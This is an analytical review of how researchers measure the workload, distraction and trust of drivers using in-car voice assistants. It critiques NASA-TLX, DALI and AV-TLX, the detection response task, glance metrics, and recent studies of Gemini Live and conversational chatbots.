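NASA still describes the overall score as a weighted average. The argument for weighting is that people mean different things by workload and that tasks are hard for different reasons. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) favours the full procedure because the raw and weighted averages can differ greatly in some cases, as they do in the example.

A difference between raw and weighted scores doesn't show which is better. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the two versions. The raw version was sometimes more sensitive to changes in a task, sometimes less and sometimes equally so, and she concluded that "you can take your pick." Babaei and colleagues cite an analysis by Nygren, who attributed the smaller spread between people's scores in the original research to averaging the subscales,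 not to the weights.

Another drawback of the weights is that a driver who ranks the six factors consistently has to give one of them a weight of 0, which removes it from the score however high its rating is. The top factor can never have more than a third of the total weight. In *Weight watchers*, Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021) also see problems with the original weighting method.

Researchers don't agree on when to collect the weights. Hart and Staveland wanted people to choose after doing the task, so that the weights would reflect what made that task hard. In their earlier experiments, they asked people about workload in general, and the resulting weights reduced the spread between people but did little to make the score more sensitive. Yet Hart's 2006 paper describes people making their choices at the start of a study, based on their own definition of workload. A driver who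 hasn't used the assistant yet can't know whether it will be tiring because it is slow or because its answers are hard to follow.

The raw score seems good enough for studies of in-car assistants, provided the team also publishes the average for each subscale. Readers can then recalculate the score using only the questions that another team used.

### Versions made for driving

NASA-TLX has no separate questions about looking and listening, although the case for voice assistants rests on the difference between them. The Driving Activity Load Index (DALI), which Pauzié (2008) describes in *A method to assess the driver mental workload*, rates visual demand and auditory demand separately. Its other four factors are effort of attention, temporal demand, interference with driving, and situational stress.

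*Driver's Behavior and Workload Assessment for New In-Vehicle Technologies Design* (Pauzié, Manzano and Dapzol, 2007) explains the changes. Physical demand was dropped because controlling a modern car is largely automatic for an experienced driver. Mental demand was split up because it combines perception and thought. Performance was left out because researchers can measure it directly, and because drivers' opinions of their own driving depend partly on self-esteem. Driving experts chose the factors to use instead. DALI originally had weights as well, but *Evaluation of the driver's mental workload* (Pauzié, 2014) reports that several analyses found them of little use and that they are no longer part of the procedure.

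Pauzié and colleagues tested DALI on real roads in four sessions designed to differ in difficulty. In the two hard sessions, drivers either dealt with a complex on-board system that showed several messages or found their way from memory after studying a paper map. In the two easy sessions, a guidance system or a human co-pilot gave directions. The overall scores differed between the sessions, as intended. The scores for separate factors were also informative. For example, driving from memory was demanding overall but had very low auditory demand because nobody was giving directions.

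The comparison between the guidance system and the co-pilot is the most relevant to voice assistants. Drivers reported slightly more stress with the system, but the team found no significant difference in visual demand, auditory demand or attention. The team also treated the two as equivalent in how much they interfered with driving. That conclusion is too strong because the p-value for interference was 0.058, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the study could easily have missed a real difference.

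Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025), in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*, adapted the idea for Level 3 vehicles, where the driver can stop watching the road but must take over on request. They searched the literature for influences on workload and sorted them into nine groups, guided by NASA-TLX and DALI. Seven experts reduced these to eight over three sessions. The team then wrote 23 questions, and nine experts judged whether each was necessary, relevant and clear. Nineteen questions remained, with a content validity ratio above 0.78. This ratio ranges from −1 to 1 and is about 0.78 when eight of nine experts consider a question essential.

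| | NASA-TLX | DALI | AV-TLX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for | Many tasks, originally in aviation | Drivers using an on-board system | People in Level 3 vehicles |
| Questions | 6 | 6 | 19, in eight subscales |
| Physical load | Bodily activity | None | Discomfort when taking over, cramped space |
| Senses | Part of mental demand | Separate visual and auditory demand | Displays, voice and touch |
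| Time | Time pressure in general | Time pressure while driving | Enough time to take over |
| Performance | Self-judged success | None | Strain during takeovers and personal activities |
| Feelings | Frustration | Situational stress | Frustration, safety concerns |

AV-TLX also covers contextual stress, such as bad weather, and "high-level" demands, such as whether the car's decisions are transparent. Seven of its questions apply to takeovers and 13 to automated driving, with one question in both groups, and researchers can score the groups separately. The overall score, from 1 to 7, is the average of all 19 answers, which implicitly gives more weight to subscales with more questions. The subscale for displays, voice and touch has four questions and the one for temporal demand has one, so changing every answer by one point in the first moves the overall score four times as much as in the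 second.

To test the questionnaire, the team had 25 students use a driving simulator that alternated between automated and manual driving for about 15 minutes. While the car drove itself, the students worked on a Rubik's cube puzzle on a tablet. Afterwards they filled in AV-TLX and then NASA-TLX. Cronbach's alpha for AV-TLX was 0.86. This figure is high largely because the questionnaire has 19 questions, which need an average correlation of only about 0.24 with each other to produce it.

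Total scores on AV-TLX and NASA-TLX correlated moderately, at 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.80 for the 25 people tested. The physical subscales correlated at 0.58 and the frustration subscales at 0.59, but the correlations for performance and temporal demand were practically zero. Mosaferchi and colleagues explain that the AV-TLX items on time and performance cover takeovers and personal activities, while NASA-TLX covers the whole drive. This is plausible, but it means that subscales with nearly the same name measure different things.

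The team also reports that the average AV-TLX score, 3.17 out of 7, is similar to 45 out of 100 and so fits the students' NASA-TLX average of 41.8. But the lowest possible answer is 1, not 0. On a scale from 0 to 100, 3.17 corresponds to

$$\frac{3.17 - 1}{7 - 1} \times 100 \approx 36$$

Using AV-TLX for an assistant raises two further difficulties. First, the published scoring key conflicts with the team's interpretation of the totals. The key reverses the answers to unfavourable statements, such as one about physical discomfort, which would make a high total mean low workload, but the team interprets a high total as high workload. The key also reverses a favourable statement that the car's vocal interactions are well designed, which is the statement most relevant to a voice assistant. Second, some statements mix workload with trust. One says that the person's mental load fell because they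 trusted the car's sensors. A researcher who correlated AV-TLX with a trust questionnaire would therefore find some relationship because both measure trust.

### Physical load

For someone using a voice assistant, physical load can come from reaching for a button, tapping a screen, or holding an arm out while the car goes over bumps. In a Level 3 vehicle, it can also come from sitting in a cramped position with a laptop or tablet.

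Speaking takes little physical effort, so physical ratings are often low, and researchers may see little reason to collect them. Hart and Staveland's original experiments involved no heavy exertion, and participants generally rated physical effort low. If every driver rated the physical demand of every version of an assistant at exactly 10, including the question would lower the raw score and shrink the differences between versions by a sixth. The effect size wouldn't change, because the standard deviation would shrink in the same proportion.

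Some drivers do find operating a car demanding, though. Pauzié's 2014 paper mentions a study in which adaptive cruise control substantially reduced the workload of drivers with lower-limb disabilities. A voice assistant might likewise spare a driver with limited reach some effort that most test participants would hardly notice.

*Bumpy Ride?* (Sasalovici, Ariza Nuñez and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of selecting targets in a real car, with 24 front-seat passengers who wore mixed-reality headsets. Physical demand averaged 68.5 when passengers reached out and touched virtual targets with a finger, but 36.7 when they looked at a target and pinched two fingers together. The score for touching overstates the effort of tapping a dashboard once, because passengers made hundreds of selections, with an eight-second break after every 56, and could not rest their hands between breaks when touching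 targets. They also did not have to drive. The study still shows that physical demand can be high inside a car and can differ greatly between ways of giving the same input.

This difference in physical demand does not show in the overall scores, which make the two methods look about equally demanding. While the car was moving, touching had a raw NASA-TLX score of 48.6 and the gaze method 47.9. Since the gaze method was rated lower on physical demand, it must have been rated higher on other parts of the scale. It also had the highest error rate, at 36% in the moving car.

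With an in-car assistant, physical load matters most when speech fails. Suppose the assistant mishears "Bergheim" three times and the driver ends up typing the name on the screen. If only the physical rating changes, from 10 to 40, the raw score in the earlier example rises from 35 to 40. The weighted score stays at 46 if the driver again gives physical demand a weight of 0, and the average of mental demand, temporal demand and frustration stays at 43. In reality, the other ratings would probably rise too, and DALI would pick up some of the problem through visual demand and interference. But only the physical question is directly about the reaching and tapping that speech was supposed to make unnecessary. Drivers should answer it soon after the failure, because a rating of a whole session mixes that request with all those that went well.

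### Does the combined score mean anything?

The NASA-TLX average combines the demands of a task, the effort a person puts in, how well they think they did and how they felt about it. Critics object that these are different things that can move in opposite directions. Suppose one assistant works well but requires concentration, so a driver rates effort at 60 and performance at 10, where a lower performance rating is better. Another is easy to talk to but keeps getting the address wrong, so the driver rates effort at 20 and performance at 50. If the other four ratings average 35 in each case, both assistants get a raw score of 35. But the first may be taking attention away from the road, while the second mainly needs better speech recognition or search.

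Performance is the most contested of the six subscales. Babaei and colleagues report an objection from de Waard and Lewis-Evans that the score treats good performance as a sign of low workload, even though people under high workload often try harder and keep their performance up. In Hart and Staveland's own validation study, performance correlated less strongly with people's ratings of overall workload (0.46) than the other five subscales did (0.67 to 0.84).

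Hart and Staveland included a rating of performance because people who believe they are failing may work harder or give up, which affects their later workload. They kept frustration to learn how a task affects the person as well as what it demands. Across five kinds of task, the six ratings together accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation in how people rated their overall workload. When participants in another study repeated their ratings after four weeks, the two sets correlated at 0.83.

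These are good figures, but the validation study had only six participants, all men, and it compared their ratings with other ratings from the same people. The results show that the six questions cover most of what people mean by workload, but they can't show that the answers reflect a single quantity. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) notes that the original publication had no test of whether the questions form one factor or several.

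Critics also point out that the subscales overlap, so the score may partly count the same thing several times. Hart replied in 2006 that the correlations show that all six measure some aspect of "the same underlying entity." Correlations alone can't settle this, because a difficult request may raise effort, time pressure and frustration together as separate consequences of its difficulty. Her other argument, that researchers can use the separate ratings to find where a problem lies, is more convincing. At least 40 of the studies she reviewed analysed the subscales instead of an overall score. This argument supports using the questionnaire, but it also supports much of the critics' case against averaging the ratings.

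Pauzié defends subjective ratings more modestly, as "evaluation" rather than "measurement". She considers them crude but useful for comparing situations and noticing effort that doesn't show in driving performance. Consistent with this distinction, Hart and Staveland accepted that equal steps on their scale might not represent equal amounts of workload, and Babaei and colleagues cite later work by Estes that found an S-shaped relationship between scores and workload. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean twice the workload of a score of 30.

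The recent review by Babaei and colleagues found that researchers often ignore such limits. The 75 papers they reviewed used 22 different terms for what the NASA-TLX measures, including cognitive load, task difficulty and effort. Six papers compared workload on only some of the subscales, and two used mental demand alone. Several teams included the questionnaire in a general usability test without any research question about workload.

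Babaei and colleagues also ran an online experiment, with usable data from 98 people, to test whether the NASA-TLX score responds to difficulty. Participants typed with a single key, which they pressed when the right group of letters lit up. The groups lit up one after another, each for 1,000 milliseconds in the easy version and 500 in the hard one. People needed 11.8 steps per character in the hard version and 5.6 in the easy version. But the average NASA-TLX score was 48 for the hard version and 52 for the easy one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

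The team concludes that the questionnaire may be too insensitive for many studies of this kind. However, participants may not have found the hard version much harder. It needed twice as many steps but ran at twice the speed, so each character took 5.9 seconds, compared with 5.6 in the easy version. Each participant also used only one version, with nothing to compare it to, and differences between people could easily have hidden a small effect. The result is a good reason to distrust comparisons between separate groups of drivers, but it is weaker evidence against studies in which every driver tries every assistant.

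A reasonable compromise is to treat the average score as a summary and check the six subscales before relying on it. The average describes the result well if an assistant lowers all six ratings, but it is of little use if the assistant lowers effort and raises frustration.

### A chatbot assessment without a workload score

Some researchers study conversation that is meant not to burden drivers, but don't ask the drivers about workload. Novotný and Kotas (2025), in *Assessment of Conversational Chatbots for Driving Support Applications*, looked for a chatbot that could keep tired drivers alert through undemanding conversation. Twenty people drove a simulator built around a Škoda interior and talked in Czech with the 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Pi for about ten minutes each, on topics including the weather, routes, hotels and sights along the way. The abstract mentions maintaining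 attention without increasing mental load, but the participants rated six other qualities: speed, naturalness, understanding of context, depth, appropriateness of the answers, and quality of the Czech.

Participants also rated how important each quality was, and put appropriateness first, at 9.8 out of 10. ChatGPT was rated highest for appropriateness, at 8.63, followed by Gemini at 7.50, DeepSeek at 6.25 and Pi at 3.63. The researchers also checked the facts. Completely wrong answers, such as restaurants that didn't exist, averaged 0.13 per participant for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Gemini, 1.13 for DeepSeek and 1.50 for Pi.

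The final scores were much further apart than the ratings: 92.29% for ChatGPT, 70.12% for Gemini, 60.03% for DeepSeek and 23.47% for Pi. Novotný and Kotas converted each average rating into 9 points if it was above 8, 3 points if it was at least 4, and 1 point if it was lower. They then weighted the points by importance and added a seventh criterion for wrong answers. ChatGPT's 8.13 for depth therefore received three times as many points as Gemini's 7.25. Weighting the original six ratings by importance and averaging them instead gives about 8.4 for ChatGPT, 7.9 for Gemini, 7.6 for DeepSeek and 4.2 for Pi. The order is the same, but ChatGPT leads Gemini by half a point in these averages and by 22 percentage points in the final scores.

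None of these figures measures how much effort the conversations took. A chatbot's answers can be deep and appropriate but exhausting to follow in traffic. Gemini also kept sending links to places although it was instructed not to, and a driver has to look at the screen and tap it to use a link. DALI would have suited this study, since it separates visual from auditory demand. Novotný and Kotas cite an earlier experiment that used it, in which people found a voice assistant that started conversations about as demanding as one that waited for them to speak. They would even want the workload to rise a little for a drowsy driver on an empty motorway, because too little mental activity is part of the danger.

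## Do workload ratings agree with reaction times and eye movements?

Hart and Staveland checked their six workload questions against another rating from the same people. A stricter check compares ratings with drivers' behavior, such as reacting to a signal or looking away from the road. Ratings tend to agree with behavior when the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. They agree less well for moderately difficult tasks, which seem to include talking to an in-car assistant.

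### A button press every few seconds

The detection response task (DRT) measures cognitive load by giving drivers a small extra job. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016), the international standard for the test, describes the procedure:

1. Researchers give the driver a button and a source of signals. The signal is either a small red light, on a headband or in the forward view, or a vibration on the body.
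2. A new signal starts 3 to 5 seconds after the start of the last one. The gap varies at random, so the driver can't anticipate it. The signal lasts one second at most and stops when the driver presses the button.
3. A press between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts is a hit. An earlier press is too fast to be a reaction. If the driver doesn't press the button in that window, the signal is a miss.
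4. Researchers average the response times of the hits and divide the number of misses by the number of signals. They compare both figures with those for driving without the extra task.

Signals come every four seconds on average, or about 15 a minute. A driver who misses three of those 15 has a miss rate of 0.20.

The test assumes that planning, deciding and remembering all draw on one limited mental resource. If a conversation uses much of it, the driver reacts late or not at all. But the driver also needs a free hand to press the button, so ISO advises caution with tasks that require at least one hand movement per second. Typing "Bergheim" on a screen could slow the presses simply because it occupies a hand, which saying the name does not.

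The two DRT measures, response time and miss rate, can also fail in different ways. Response times are recorded only when drivers respond to a signal, so they leave out missed signals, which may occur when load is highest. Miss rates are of little use when people miss almost nothing, a problem that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had when it compared versions of the test with and without driving. A newer standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), pairs the DRT with a "box task" to measure visual-manual demand as well as cognitive demand.

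### Where drivers look

Researchers can observe visual distraction more directly, with eye-tracking glasses or a camera pointed at the driver's face. They usually report the average length of a glance at the device and the total time the driver looked away from the road during a task.

American guidelines from NHTSA and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, an industry group, treat 2 seconds as the longest acceptable single glance. NHTSA limits total glance time to 12 seconds, and the Alliance limits it to 20. Monk and colleagues explain that these guidelines cover screens and buttons. NHTSA has published none for voice systems, so researchers apply the existing limits to them.

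Limits on glance time don't fit conversation very well. A driver who glances at the screen for half a second every ten seconds reaches the 12-second limit on total glance time after four minutes, even if each glance is harmless. An average can also hide a dangerous glance. For example, nine glances of 0.5 seconds and one of 2.5 seconds average only 0.7 seconds.

Drivers can look at the road without taking it in, so a driver who is deep in thought can still have an excellent eyes-off-road score. *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which drivers were less than half as likely to recognise objects they had passed if they had been talking on a hands-free phone. In the paper's own on-road experiment, drivers looked left and right less often at junctions and crossings as cognitive load rose.

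### Pupils, heartbeats and lane position

Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and an eye tracker can record them without interrupting the driver. But they also respond strongly to light, so a tunnel or a low sun can mask the effect. Heart rate also tends to rise with effort, but stress, movement and speaking raise it too. Neither measure distinguishes overload from useful alertness. On a monotonous simulated motorway, for example, drivers had larger pupils while a digital assistant chatted to them, but they also kept their lane better.

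Lane keeping is more directly related to safety, but it is hard to interpret. Strayer and colleagues report that a car's position in the lane varies more when the driver is visually distracted and less when the driver is cognitively distracted. Bends and crosswinds also affect lane position. Strayer and colleagues cite two reviews in which cognitive distraction consistently slowed reactions but had no reliable effect on basic steering and speed control, which is a good reason to use the detection response task (DRT).

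### Earlier attempts to compare tasks

Strayer's team did its 2013 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, and wanted one scale for all kinds of cognitive distraction. Participants did the same tasks in a laboratory, a simulator and a real car. The researchers combined DRT results, NASA-TLX ratings, brain activity and driving measures into one score, $x$, and rescaled it:

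$$\text{rating} = 1 + 4 \times \frac{x_{\text{task}} - x_{\text{driving only}}}{x_{\text{memory task}} - x_{\text{driving only}}}$$

On this scale, driving alone scores 1 and the operation span task (OSPAN), in which people check sums while memorising words, scores 5. The radio scored 1.21, a hands-free call 2.27 and dictating emails to a flawless speech system 3.06. *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 3.34 for the voice systems of ten 2015 cars, tested with 257 people. These scores can't be used to test whether ratings agree with behaviour, because they include the ratings. NASA-TLX made up a quarter of the 2013 score and half of the 2016 one.

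*Assessing Cognitive Demand during Natural Language Interactions with a Digital Driving Assistant* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2016) tested an assistant closer to today's. Twenty-five people each made four simulator drives: one talking to the assistant, one on a hands-free call, one recalling digits after a delay and one with no extra task. Ratings, a vibration-based detection task, physiological arousal and driving measures all showed that recalling digits was the hardest. Talking to the assistant and talking on the phone produced about the same workload, which was low to medium. However, a hidden person played the assistant (a "Wizard of Oz" setup), which may have made it unusually easy to talk to.

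### Gemini Live on public roads

In a study published in January 2026, Monk and colleagues had drivers talk to a real assistant based on a large language model, a pre-release version of Gemini Live, through the car's screen and Android Auto. Drivers spent about 72 minutes in a 2025 Chevrolet Trailblazer on a route around Bowie, Maryland, with no highways, few stops and a top speed limit of 45 mph. They wore eye-tracking glasses, a vibrating device on the collarbone and a button on the left middle finger.

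Each driver did five tasks, in varying order:

- visual guidance, which meant following a silent map for five minutes;
- hands-free calls of about a minute and a half with an experimenter;
- single-turn requests to Gemini, with one question and one answer, which took about 35 seconds;
- multi-turn conversations with Gemini, which averaged just over two minutes;
- OSPAN, for five to six minutes.

The map stayed on the screen throughout, so visual guidance was the baseline for the other four tasks. The table gives the main results. The share of time spent looking at the screen is a rough estimate from the average glance length and the average interval between glances.

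| | Visual guidance | Hands-free call | Gemini, single-turn | Gemini, multi-turn | OSPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRT miss rate | 0.287 | 0.431 | 0.445 | 0.430 | 0.523 |
| Average glance at screen (s) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Average interval between glances (s) | 10.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 19.1 |
| Total time looking at screen (s) | 16.5 | 13.2 | 5.6 | 10.1 | 13.3 |
| Approximate share of time looking at screen | 5% | 6% | 15% | 8% | 2% |
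| Median rating of mental demand (1–5) | 1 | 1 | 1 (both kinds together) | 1 (both kinds together) | 4.5 |

Drivers missed significantly more signals in the other four tasks than with visual guidance. The effect sizes were 0.63 for calls and multi-turn conversations, 0.69 for single-turn requests and 1.04 for OSPAN. Drivers missed significantly fewer signals during calls and multi-turn conversations than during OSPAN.

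Response times separated the tasks less well. They averaged 0.886 seconds with visual guidance, 0.989 in multi-turn conversations and 1.034 during OSPAN. Only the last two were significantly slower than visual guidance, and neither the calls nor either kind of Gemini task differed significantly from OSPAN. The response times therefore don't support the claim in the paper's discussion that calls and multi-turn conversations were significantly easier than OSPAN, which it bases on both response times and miss rates.

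Drivers rated how far they agreed with statements about each task, such as that it took "a lot of mental effort", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For visual guidance, calls and Gemini, the median was 1 for effort, frustration, and mental, physical and temporal demand. For OSPAN, the medians were 4.5 for mental demand, 4 for temporal demand, 3 for effort, 2 for frustration and 1 for physical demand. The median for visual distraction was 1.5 for Gemini and 1 for everything else.

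Monk and colleagues conclude that the ratings closely tracked the objective measures, and that Gemini Live is about as demanding as a hands-free call. They say this second finding supports the "safe deployment" of such assistants.

### Do those conclusions hold up?

Drivers rated OSPAN as the hardest task and also missed the most DRT signals during it. For the easier tasks, the two measures did not agree. Drivers missed about 29% of signals while following the map and about 43% while talking to a person or to Gemini, but their median ratings of mental demand were the same for all three.

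The ratings may have been too crude to show a difference. Someone who finds a conversation mildly tiring can still strongly disagree that it took "a lot" of effort. A median of 1 means only that at least half the drivers chose 1, so it would be the same whether 55% or 95% did. In the final questionnaire, a nearly identical statement about Gemini had a median of 2. Drivers gave one set of ratings for both kinds of Gemini task, so the ratings can't show whether one kind was harder than the other.

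The paper's statement that OSPAN was more demanding than both kinds of Gemini task has firm support only for multi-turn conversations. The miss rate for single-turn tasks did not differ significantly from that for OSPAN, though it came close. Applying the team's correction for multiple comparisons to the published t-value gives a p-value of about 0.06. The single-turn estimate is still closer to the phone call than to OSPAN, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that single-turn tasks and OSPAN are equal.

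Single-turn requests are also hard to measure. A 35-second request contains only about nine signals, so one extra miss raises that trial's miss rate by 11 percentage points. Averaging over several requests and drivers helps, but each trial still provides far less data than a five-minute task.

The glance results depend on the measure. Single-turn requests had the shortest total glance time and were the only task to meet NHTSA's criterion, which requires at least 85% of participants to average under 12 seconds. Calls and multi-turn conversations met only the Alliance's 20-second limit. But single-turn requests did well largely because they were short. Drivers looked at the screen for a larger share of the time during these requests than during any other task, probably in part because they had to tap it twice to start Gemini.

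The average interval between those glances, 3.9 seconds, was also below the 6 seconds that the team cites as enough for a driver to rebuild a picture of the road. The researchers coded only whether a driver's eyes were on the screen, so drivers may not have spent even the longer intervals looking at the road. The intervals probably include looks at the mirrors and the speedometer. Every average glance length was well under 2 seconds, but the averages don't show how many individual glances lasted longer than that.

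Drivers also missed many signals. Hit rates were below 80% in every task, which is why the team warns against interpreting response times alone. The drivers in Maryland detected only 71% of signals when they were just following a map, whereas average hit rates in the 2016 Utah study by Strayer and colleagues stayed above 75% even during OSPAN. The studies used different signals and roads. The Utah study used a light at the edge of the driver's vision on a 25 mph route. Some drivers in Maryland may not have felt the vibration over the movement of the car, or may have stopped paying attention to it. If that affected all five tasks equally, the comparison between them is still fair, but the miss rates don't measure cognitive load alone.

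The number of participants is also unclear. Monk and colleagues recruited 32 drivers and excluded six, which leaves 26, but they describe three women and three men in each of four age groups, which makes 24, their target. According to the abstract, 32 drivers completed the tasks. The reasons for the exclusions matter more than a difference of two people, which would probably not change the results much. Those reasons included driving ability and leaving early, so some of the excluded drivers may have found the tasks especially hard.

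The researchers could also discard a trial if the driver made a mistake, such as missing a turn, and replace it with a practice trial. If the conversation caused the mistake, discarding the trial would remove from the data some of the distraction the study was meant to measure.

All participants used a voice assistant at least three times a week, so the results may not apply to beginners. Some still struggled at first with longer conversations and talked over Gemini. The team found no increase in cognitive load during conversations of up to 14 turns or 6 minutes. But drivers chose when to stop, so the longest conversations may come mainly from people who found them easy.

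Google employs two of the five authors, paid for the study, and helped design it and decide to submit it for publication. This involvement is a reason to give the figures more weight than the summary, and to want a replication by a team without ties to the company. It doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the paper reports most of the figures that count against its conclusions.

### Why drivers can feel fine and still react late

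Workload ratings often agree with reaction times. In the 2013 study by Strayer and colleagues, NASA-TLX ratings and DRT results both worsened across the eight conditions in the laboratory, the simulator and the car. The study used a 21-point scale, which can capture smaller differences than five levels of agreement. However, even when the averages for different tasks agree, the drivers who report the most effort may not be the ones who miss the most signals.

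One reason workload ratings can disagree with the other measures is that drivers compensate for extra demands. In the simulator, people followed the car in front at a greater distance when they had a demanding extra task. A driver who makes driving easier this way may honestly report little strain. But the drivers didn't compensate fully, because they still braked later even when the researchers adjusted for the extra distance.

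Drivers may also neglect the DRT in busy moments to protect their driving, since nothing bad happens when they ignore a vibration. A high miss rate can then show that drivers had little attention to spare, but not that they drove worse. Monk and colleagues did not report braking or lane keeping, so their study can't separate these possibilities.

Ratings can also disagree with reaction times because they rely on memory. The DRT takes a reading every few seconds, while a questionnaire collects one judgement about the whole task, which a few hard seconds in an easy conversation may not affect. A delay before the rating makes this worse. The Gemini Live paper describes ratings after each task in one place and at the end of data collection in another, so the length of its delay is unclear.

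In the study of ten cars, Strayer and colleagues also found that drivers reacted more slowly for up to 27 seconds after a voice command had ended. At 25 mph, a car travels about 300 metres in that time. Drivers rating the workload of the command will probably leave this period out, because they think the task is already over.

Finally, people tend to underestimate their distraction because noticing it also takes attention. Drivers who miss a vibration or a pedestrian usually don't know they missed anything, so even a badly distracted driver can sincerely agree with the statement "I remained aware of the road." In the Gemini Live study, median agreement with that statement was the same for OSPAN, phone calls and Gemini, at 4 out of 5, although drivers missed more than half the signals during OSPAN.

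### Does cognitive load cause crashes?

Even a perfect measure of cognitive load would not show how dangerous that load is. ISO states that its test implies no direct relationship with crash risk. For example, watching a pedestrian for several seconds takes little thought, but it is very dangerous if it takes the driver's eyes off the road.

The argument became public when Strayer, Turrill and colleagues presented their scale in *Assessing Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile* (2015), which a journal published alongside comments from other experts. One of the comments, *Cognitive Distraction in the Wild* (2015), describes agreement that looking away from the road raises crash risk, but growing controversy about tasks that leave drivers' eyes on the road. *Cognitive Workload ≠ Crash Risk* (2015) calls it tempting but unwarranted to equate a task's workload with its relative crash risk.

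In experiments, drivers with a high cognitive load brake later and check less often for hazards, and both should cause more crashes if nothing else changes. In their 2013 report, Strayer and colleagues called it reasonable to assume that crash risk rises with cognitive distraction, but acknowledged that nobody had yet comprehensively mapped the relationship between them. In their view, hands-free devices can still be risky to use.

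The case against comes mostly from naturalistic studies, in which cameras record people's ordinary driving for months. Researchers compare how often an activity occurs before crashes with how often it occurs in normal driving, using an odds ratio in which 1 means no association. An analysis by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found a ratio of 1.83 for phone use involving the hands and eyes and 2.22 for texting. The large studies cited by Monk and colleagues were also naturalistic, and found no rise in crashes during conversations, including hands-free calls. Transport Topics' *Distraction, Fatigue Continue to Challenge Drivers, Study Says* reports that a study of truck drivers even found hands-free phone use "protective", probably because it relieves boredom.

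Critics doubt that such figures show the effect of the conversation itself. In slides published by Drive Smart Virginia (2017), the researcher Paul Atchley uses an early study of 100 cars to illustrate the harm caused by badly done or badly applied science. The study's odds ratio implied that phone users were safer. Results also depended on the comparison in a large set of American naturalistic data, where mainly cognitive activities carried extra risk relative to driving by people who were alert, attentive and sober, but not relative to all driving. In that analysis, the odds ratio for hands-free calls alone was not raised.

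The reply to the 2015 comments, *Driven to distraction*, reconciles the two kinds of evidence much as Monk and colleagues do, by noting that ordinary drivers regulate themselves, whereas experimenters decide when people talk. It adds that self-regulation can hide a real effect of cognitive load on crash risk. It also cites aviation's "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in critical phases of a flight.

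This explanation is plausible, and it means both sides can be right. The experiments show how a conversation impairs drivers at a moment they did not choose, while the naturalistic studies show the risk of conversations that drivers mostly could choose or pause. The naturalistic evidence is a good reason not to convert a DRT score into a number of crashes, but it doesn't show that cognitive load is harmless when the driver has less control over the timing, for example because an assistant starts talking during a merge.

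For that reason, the good record of hands-free calls may not carry over to assistants. In the Gemini Live study, participants couldn't choose when to start a task, and when a student driver ahead stopped abruptly, the experimenter paused the task. Researchers would need to record people using assistants in their own cars to find out whether drivers delay requests or break off conversations as readily as they seem to with phone calls.

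## What is a driver trusting when an assistant sounds human?

When an assistant based on a large language model sounds like a person, a driver who trusts it may be trusting the voice, the car's driving system or the company behind them. What the driver is trusting is less obvious than on a hands-free call, where the driver knows who is at the other end. Trust questionnaires often don't specify what is being trusted. They also differ in whether they cover the assistant's competence or an emotional bond with it, and in a simulator study at Virginia Tech the results depended on which one the questions covered.

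### Forty drivers and the same sympathetic remarks

Bond and colleagues named their assistant CARA (Conversational Automotive Response Agent) and ran it on GPT-4 through the ChatGPT app. The 40 participants drove a simulated car with no automation. Each made three drives of about 15 minutes, one with no agent, one with a scripted agent and one with CARA, in varying order. Each drive included four unpleasant events, such as a jaywalking child, a driver who cut in, or a car that didn't move when the light turned green.

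After each event, both agents made the same sympathetic remark in the same voice. When the car ahead ignored the green light, the remark began, "Oh, this is so annoying." A hidden operator played these remarks by hand. The scripted agent could do nothing more, but CARA could respond to the driver's reply, and the driver could start a conversation at any time by saying "Hey, CARA." Because the remarks were identical, differences in the agents' ratings should come mainly from the conversation.

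Participants rated each agent on McAllister's two kinds of trust, on the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (competence, warmth and discomfort) and on the Godspeed questionnaires, which were originally written for robots. The questionnaires have different ranges, so the averages below can be compared only within a row.

| Rating | Scripted agent | CARA | Significant at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect-based trust | 2.63 | 3.77 | Yes (p = 0.001) |
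| Cognition-based trust | 4.64 | 4.82 | No |
| Competence | 4.29 | 5.03 | Yes (p = 0.010) |
| Warmth | 3.67 | 4.17 | No |
| Discomfort | 2.01 | 2.12 | No |
| Animacy (seeming alive) | 2.62 | 3.07 | Yes (p = 0.023) |
| Human-likeness | 2.61 | 2.87 | No |
| Likeability | 3.75 | 3.97 | No |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.51 | 3.79 | No |
| Perceived safety | 3.44 | 3.72 | No |

Affect-based trust rose by 1.14 points, or about 0.8 of the standard deviation between people, which counts as a large effect. Cognition-based trust rose by only 0.18 points, or about 0.1 of a standard deviation. Averaging the two scores would give 3.6 for the scripted agent and 4.3 for CARA, and a carmaker might wrongly conclude that drivers would now rely on the assistant's directions more readily. If the questionnaire had covered only competence and dependability, the carmaker could have made the opposite mistake and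 concluded that conversation made no difference to trust.

The Godspeed questions on perceived safety are about how anxious or relaxed a person feels, so even a significant rise in the score would not have meant that drivers considered the assistant safe to use.

### Is it really warmth against competence?

The other ratings don't support the conclusion that drivers warmed to CARA without thinking it any more competent. On the robot scale, competence rose significantly and warmth did not, although warmth also rose by half a point and the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

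The wording of the questions may explain part of this. The robot scale's competence score includes the words "interactive" and "responsive", which apply more to an agent that can answer than to one that can't. Cognition-based trust depends more on a record of dependable work. The warmth scores were less likely to differ because both agents had offered the same sympathy.

Some of the 1.14-point rise in affect-based trust may also reflect what CARA could do rather than what drivers felt about it. One of McAllister's statements is about whether the other party will want to listen. The scripted agent couldn't take in a reply, so a driver who gives it a low rating on that statement is reporting a fact. Even with CARA, the average was 3.77, slightly below the midpoint of 4 on a seven-point scale, so drivers on the whole did not claim to have a bond with it.

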